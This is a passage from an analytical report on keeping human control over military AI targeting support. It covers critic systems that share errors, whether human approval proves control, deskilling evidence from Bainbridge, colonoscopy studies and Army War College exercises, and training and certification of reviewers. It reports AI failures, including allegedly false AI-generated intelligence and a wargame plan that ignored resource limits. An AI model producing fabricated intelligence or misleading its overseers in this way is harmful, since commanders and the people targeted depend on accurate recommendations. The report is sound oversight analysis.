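One objection is that the critic may share the first system's errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) tested many language models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Buying the critic from another vendor is therefore a weak safeguard, and an even weaker one if both systems read the same database.

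Suppose the first system makes 20 errors, and the critic normally catches 80 percent (all figures are invented). If ten of the errors come from an old record that both systems use, the critic might catch only one of those and eight of the other ten, for a total of nine. The officer may still believe that it catches 16 and therefore check less carefully.

The critic could also use up the time that the first system saved. If reading its argument and checking the facts takes four minutes, each ten-minute review would take 14. The two officers would still be busy for less than a third of their shifts. But the commander's 24 decisions would take 336 of the 360 minutes available, and under the earlier queueing model the mean wait would rise from 20 minutes to more than three hours. People would also learn to ignore a critic told to object to everything, as doctors learned to ignore hospital alerts.

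Summers acknowledges that questioning a machine's reasoning can take up the time it saves, and that automation bias and opaque reasoning make the task harder. He replies that such problems are "design requirements" for AI in oversight rather than arguments against it. He also admits that his approach would require governments to trust the technology more than they do now.

The reply is reasonable but incomplete. A shared database is a reason to give the critic separate sources, and a slow critic could be limited to the few strikes where an objection would matter most. But these are design requirements, and Summers offers no test results to show that any design meets them. A headquarters could test the critic by giving the same planted errors to officers with and without it, then comparing the errors caught, the sound strikes refused and the minutes spent. If the critic does not improve the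 results enough to justify the time, the headquarters should leave it out.

### Whether a human decision proves human control

On March 11, 2026, during the Iran war, Admiral Cooper of Central Command wrote that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). His statement is a clear commitment about who decides, and no public evidence shows that Maven has launched a strike without human approval.

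In September, critics challenged what such a commitment proves at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists witnesses including researchers and advocates from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment. Oliverio reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. On this view, pressing an approval button does not show that the person had the time, evidence and freedom to do anything else.

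The critics have the stronger argument because their claim is narrower. They only need to show that Cooper's statement would be true whether officers in Iran approved strikes blindly or examined every file with great care. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general quoted by Task & Purpose, says the critical distinction is whether AI supports the kill chain or controls it. A rule about who makes the final decision cannot show which of these AI is doing in a given headquarters.

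Central Command could make a stronger case with figures on how long officers kept files open, how often they refused or changed a recommendation, how often they chose something other than the top option, and how many planted errors they caught. It could release these as totals without identifying targets.

An outside investigator may have to collect the figures. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to investigate two reported failures. One is the Minab strike. The other is an interdiction called off after intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific allegedly included false AI-generated information. Nobody has independently established what happened in the second case. If the reports are accurate, the inspectors should find out who stopped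 the operation and why they doubted the intelligence, because a human check may have worked.

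## Keeping enough people who can judge

Every check in the fictional headquarters, from the escalation rules to the planted errors, needs people who can tell a bad recommendation from a good one, a skill they learned through routine work. An analyst who notices a soccer pitch beside a supposed barracks has probably looked at hundreds of ordinary barracks first. If software takes over the ordinary images, the headquarters saves the analyst's time now but may have no one with the experience to replace the analyst later.

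The shortage takes time to appear. Suppose each of the three expert reviewers leaves after three years (all figures for this headquarters are invented). The headquarters then needs one new expert a year. If training takes two years and half the trainees qualify, it must take on two trainees a year and keep four in training. If it stopped taking trainees today, those already in training would fill the vacancies for two years, so the saving would seem to have no drawback until the third year.

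### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of this problem, covers industrial plants and flight decks. Bainbridge observed that engineers automate what they can and leave people the rest, mainly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may now perform like an inexperienced one. But operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, when they need more skill than usual.

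Bainbridge's argument about knowledge applies more directly to a headquarters than her argument about manual control. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They understand and remember little of what they are taught in a classroom unless they also practice it. She noted a concern that the automated plants of her time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. A targeting staff whose senior analysts learned their trade before Maven may be in the same position.

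People can safely lose a skill to a machine that is better at it, as most have with long division, when the machine is always available and its answers are easy to check. But in war, an enemy can jam the link or feed the software false data. Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in installing a computer because it decides better than the operator and then asking the operator to check its decisions. The operator can judge only whether a result looks acceptable. A reviewer doing an audit has more time, but still has to know what a sound answer looks like.

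She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to intervene. A headquarters that pays for its software by cutting training therefore takes a risk that grows as the software improves.

Bainbridge relied mostly on reasoning and a few studies of plant operators, but a later experiment supports part of her argument. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognizing failed instruments. The researchers had no test results from before the pilots used automation, so they could not measure how much skill each had lost.

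### Moral deskilling

A newer claim is that commanders could lose the ability to weigh harm against gain. The philosopher Shannon Vallor applied the phrase "moral deskilling" to the military in 2013. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, base their argument on Aristotle, who thought people acquire practical wisdom by deliberating about particular cases, much as they become brave by doing brave acts. On this view, a commander who keeps deferring to software forms a habit of deference, which is harmful even if the software's answers are better than the commander's own.

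Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the U.S. Army's Command and General Staff School, give no measurements to support their argument. They describe Israel's use of AI in Gaza but decline to judge whether it deskilled any leaders there.

Having software prepare answers for commanders may weaken the judgment of majors and captains more than that of generals. Commanders have always accepted answers prepared by their staffs, and few people think a good staff ruins a general's judgment. But preparing those answers gives practice to majors who may command a force later, and no officer gets that practice when software prepares them.

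The way the fictional headquarters sorts decisions adds to this problem. The commander gets the strikes that trade one value against another, while the colonel mostly approves strikes on launchers in empty desert. After a year, the colonel will have approved thousands of strikes but weighed very few hard ones.

Moral deskilling is difficult to measure because hard cases have no agreed answers. But an examiner could have officers review a target file without software and count how many morally important facts they notice unprompted, such as when the school day ends.

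### Endoscopists in Poland and Norway

The best-known measurement of skill after exposure to AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centers that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it or not depending on the date. It compares 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 that doctors performed without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

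The share of examinations that found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The uncertainty range for this six-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

But the doctors' workload also increased. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, so the centers took more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra work might explain the fall. The largest declines also came at the centers with the highest initial rates, so part of the fall may have been unusually good results returning to normal.

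Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimeters, so the detection rates in the two countries are not directly comparable.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
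|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish doctors' rate was lower than before even with the AI on, although the drop was not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that exposure to AI weakens doctors' unaided work, which makes trials exaggerate AI's benefit. A heavier workload could also have lowered both rates.

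The Norwegian study found no significant loss in either group, but its margins of uncertainty don't rule out a modest one. The less experienced doctors also gained more than a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss may fade after doctors stop using AI. A headquarters that loses its software for an afternoon is closer to the Polish case.

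Some evidence on trainees points the other way. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences between individuals could easily account for the result.

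In the review of medical studies, Sánchez found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. That study is a reason to test for lost skill, but it isn't enough to predict how much skill a staff would lose. Finding a growth on a screen is also much more like labelling a truck than deciding whether to strike one.

### The Army War College exercises

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe two exercises from the U.S. Army War College's work with AI in July 2025. The players used Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o model.

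In a wargame set in the Pacific, a team asked the Donovan software for a plan as soon as the organizers allowed it. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players saw the flaw about 30 minutes into the game, yet one of them still deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the delay nearly cost the team the game.

In the other exercise, student strategists drafted American policy after a Chinese cyberattack. Neither their proposals nor the software's output mentioned Taiwan. One exercise with a model already more than a year old is not enough to show, as Wilcox and Metcalf conclude, that generative AI cannot reason about situations without precedent, especially when the students missed Taiwan too. The lead facilitator noticed the omission after seeing other students leave Taiwan out of their proposals once it had dropped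 out of the news. People acquire this kind of recognition by watching many ordinary cases.

Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. It shows people anchoring on a machine's answer, but neither exercise measured loss of skill, and the West Point experiment with cadets did not either. Measuring that would require testing the same people without AI before and after a period of using it.

A headquarters could run such a test itself. Reviewers would look for planted errors in files without software output, then repeat the exercise six months later with different files of equal difficulty. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 70 percent of errors caught, the staff would need about 290 faulty files each time, or about 25 for each of 12 reviewers. They would need somewhat more if reviewers differed widely in ability. A second group that did not use the software would help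 rule out other causes, such as a change in workload like the one in Poland.

### Attached, pooled or on call

Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders "when necessary" and "at the appropriate level." It leaves open whether the lawyer works in the command post or on another continent, and a headquarters has the same choice about where to put analysts and weapons specialists.

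| Arrangement | Delay | Local knowledge | Independence from the commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attached to each unit | Long when that unit is busy, even if other experts are idle | Strongest | Weakest |
| Pooled and reached remotely | Shortest if unfamiliar cases take no longer, but reviews stop if the link fails | Weaker | Stronger |
| On call for exceptions | Longest, because the expert must first catch up | Weakest on the current situation | Stronger, but only on cases the unit sends |

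How much a pool helps depends on how much local knowledge matters. Suppose three units each have their own lawyer, who is busy 70 percent of the time with six-minute reviews. As with the three expert reviewers earlier, sharing one queue cuts the average wait from 14 minutes to about three. If the pooled lawyers don't know the district and each remote review takes seven minutes instead, the average wait rises to nine minutes. At eight minutes per review, the lawyers are busy 93 percent of the time and the average wait is 35 minutes, more than double the wait when each unit has its own lawyer.

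An on-call expert has a different delay, the time needed to catch up on the situation. Bainbridge reported that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process. Suppose a weapons specialist needs 15 minutes to catch up and six to review a strike, and the officer then needs ten to decide. That takes 31 minutes, one more than the headquarters allows for a new target, unless the officer reads the file while the specialist is working.

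Independence is harder to quantify. An attached lawyer works and eats with the commander's staff and may find it uncomfortable to keep objecting. U.S. law bars Defense Department personnel from interfering with judge advocates' independent advice to commanders, but it cannot remove a lawyer's wish to get along with the staff. A pooled reviewer who reports to someone other than the commander can object more freely and may notice the same error in several units. The software should assign cases within the pool, or units will learn which reviewer approves most often and choose that one.

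The fictional headquarters would do best with a mix of attached, pooled and on-call experts. Its 26 strike exceptions a day justify an attached lawyer, while a pool could review additions to the target list, which aren't due until the end of the day. Rare questions, such as what would happen if a bomb hit a chemical plant, could go to someone on call. Trainees should probably spend time in the pool, where they can compare several experts, and with a unit, where they can learn a district.

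### Routine cases kept for practice

Bainbridge's first suggestion was to let operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. The fictional headquarters could have trainees label one in ten of its 320 daily images without seeing the software's answer. If trainees take five minutes per image instead of the usual 2.5, this adds 80 minutes of work a day. Staff would then compare each trainee's label with the software's and send disagreements to an expert, which would also expose some of the software's errors.

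With four trainees, each would read eight images a day, or about 2,000 in 250 working days. If 2 percent of the software's labels are wrong, each trainee would see only about 40 errors a year. Trainers would need to add old cases with known answers and promptly tell trainees whether they were right.

Officers also need to practice weighing harm. Each day, the colonel could write a provisional decision on two of the commander's cases before learning what the commander decided. This would take about ten minutes per case, plus a short conversation when they disagreed.

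Experts who see only exceptions can lose track of what is normal, so rotation keeps them in contact with routine work. The random audits already provide some of this contact, since they make up 60 of the experts' 168 reviews on an ordinary day. Trainees should rotate from routine work to exceptions, sitting beside an expert who is reviewing them. People need time to understand the current situation, so rotating them every few weeks makes more sense than every few hours.

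### Exercises without the system

The U.S. Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the 2000s and brought it back in 2015, partly because satellite navigation might fail or come under attack. Ringquist and Thompson similarly want staff officers to learn to plan both with and without AI, because they will sometimes have to work without it. Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to train with the models and see them fail before using them in operations.

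A headquarters could switch off its decision-support system for half a day during an exercise and record how many cases the staff complete and how many planted errors they miss. The commander could also use the result to estimate how many strikes the staff could responsibly handle in a real outage.

A staff that rehearses the same outage every month may become good at handling that outage and little else. Bainbridge warned that trainers cannot simulate unknown faults, so they should teach general problem-solving strategies. She found it ironic that plants trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on them to use their intelligence. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend her idea, arguing that training and procedures can also make a problem worse.

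Bainbridge also opposed making computers fail more often to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the computer. This is a fair objection to planted errors. Telling officers immediately that an error was planted should reduce the damage, and a headquarters can check for lost trust by watching whether officers begin to refuse sound recommendations more often.

### Certification before approving or auditing

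Before they are allowed to approve strikes, officers could take one test with no software output and another with software recommendations that are sometimes wrong. The examiner should count sound strikes rejected as well as bad strikes approved, because otherwise an officer could pass by rejecting everything. The unaided test is the more important one for auditors, because they have to form a view before they see anyone else's answer.

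The certificate should lapse after a major software change or a long absence from the work. The evidence does not support any particular interval, so a headquarters could start with six months and adjust that once retests show how fast people's results decline.

Certification reduces the number of people who can approve strikes, at least at first. If the fictional headquarters certifies only its two delegated officers and one falls ill, 16 strikes a day go back to the commander, who would need 160 minutes for them but has only 120 to spare. The headquarters should therefore certify at least three officers, which means paying for skill it will not use every day.

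Pass rates can also become a target. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, recounts how American units in Vietnam exaggerated enemy body counts to please their superiors. A commander who has to report the share of staff certified will be tempted to accept an easier test, so someone outside the command should write the test and change its files regularly.

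### What NSPM-11 requires

Current American policy concentrates on teaching people to use AI. In NSPM-11, the White House gave the director of national intelligence and the secretary of defense until October 3, 2026, to develop and implement an "AI for National Security Curriculum." The curriculum must train relevant personnel to use AI systems according to guidance and keep them informed about the newest systems' abilities and limits. Knowing those abilities and limits could help officers recognize when to distrust a recommendation.

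But the memorandum does not require people to practice without AI or to be certified before they approve or audit a machine's recommendations. It directs agencies to use special hiring and pay authorities to recruit technical AI talent, and it orders work on a reserve of outside AI experts. In December 2025, the Army announced a career field for AI and machine-learning officers. These people can help find out why a model mistakes water tankers for launchers, but they do not replace experienced lawyers, imagery analysts or weapons specialists.

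The Pentagon division that teaches the responsible-AI guidelines was also short of staff when the GAO reviewed it. NSPM-11 allows the curriculum to include unaided exercises, and a commander can order them locally without waiting for the curriculum.
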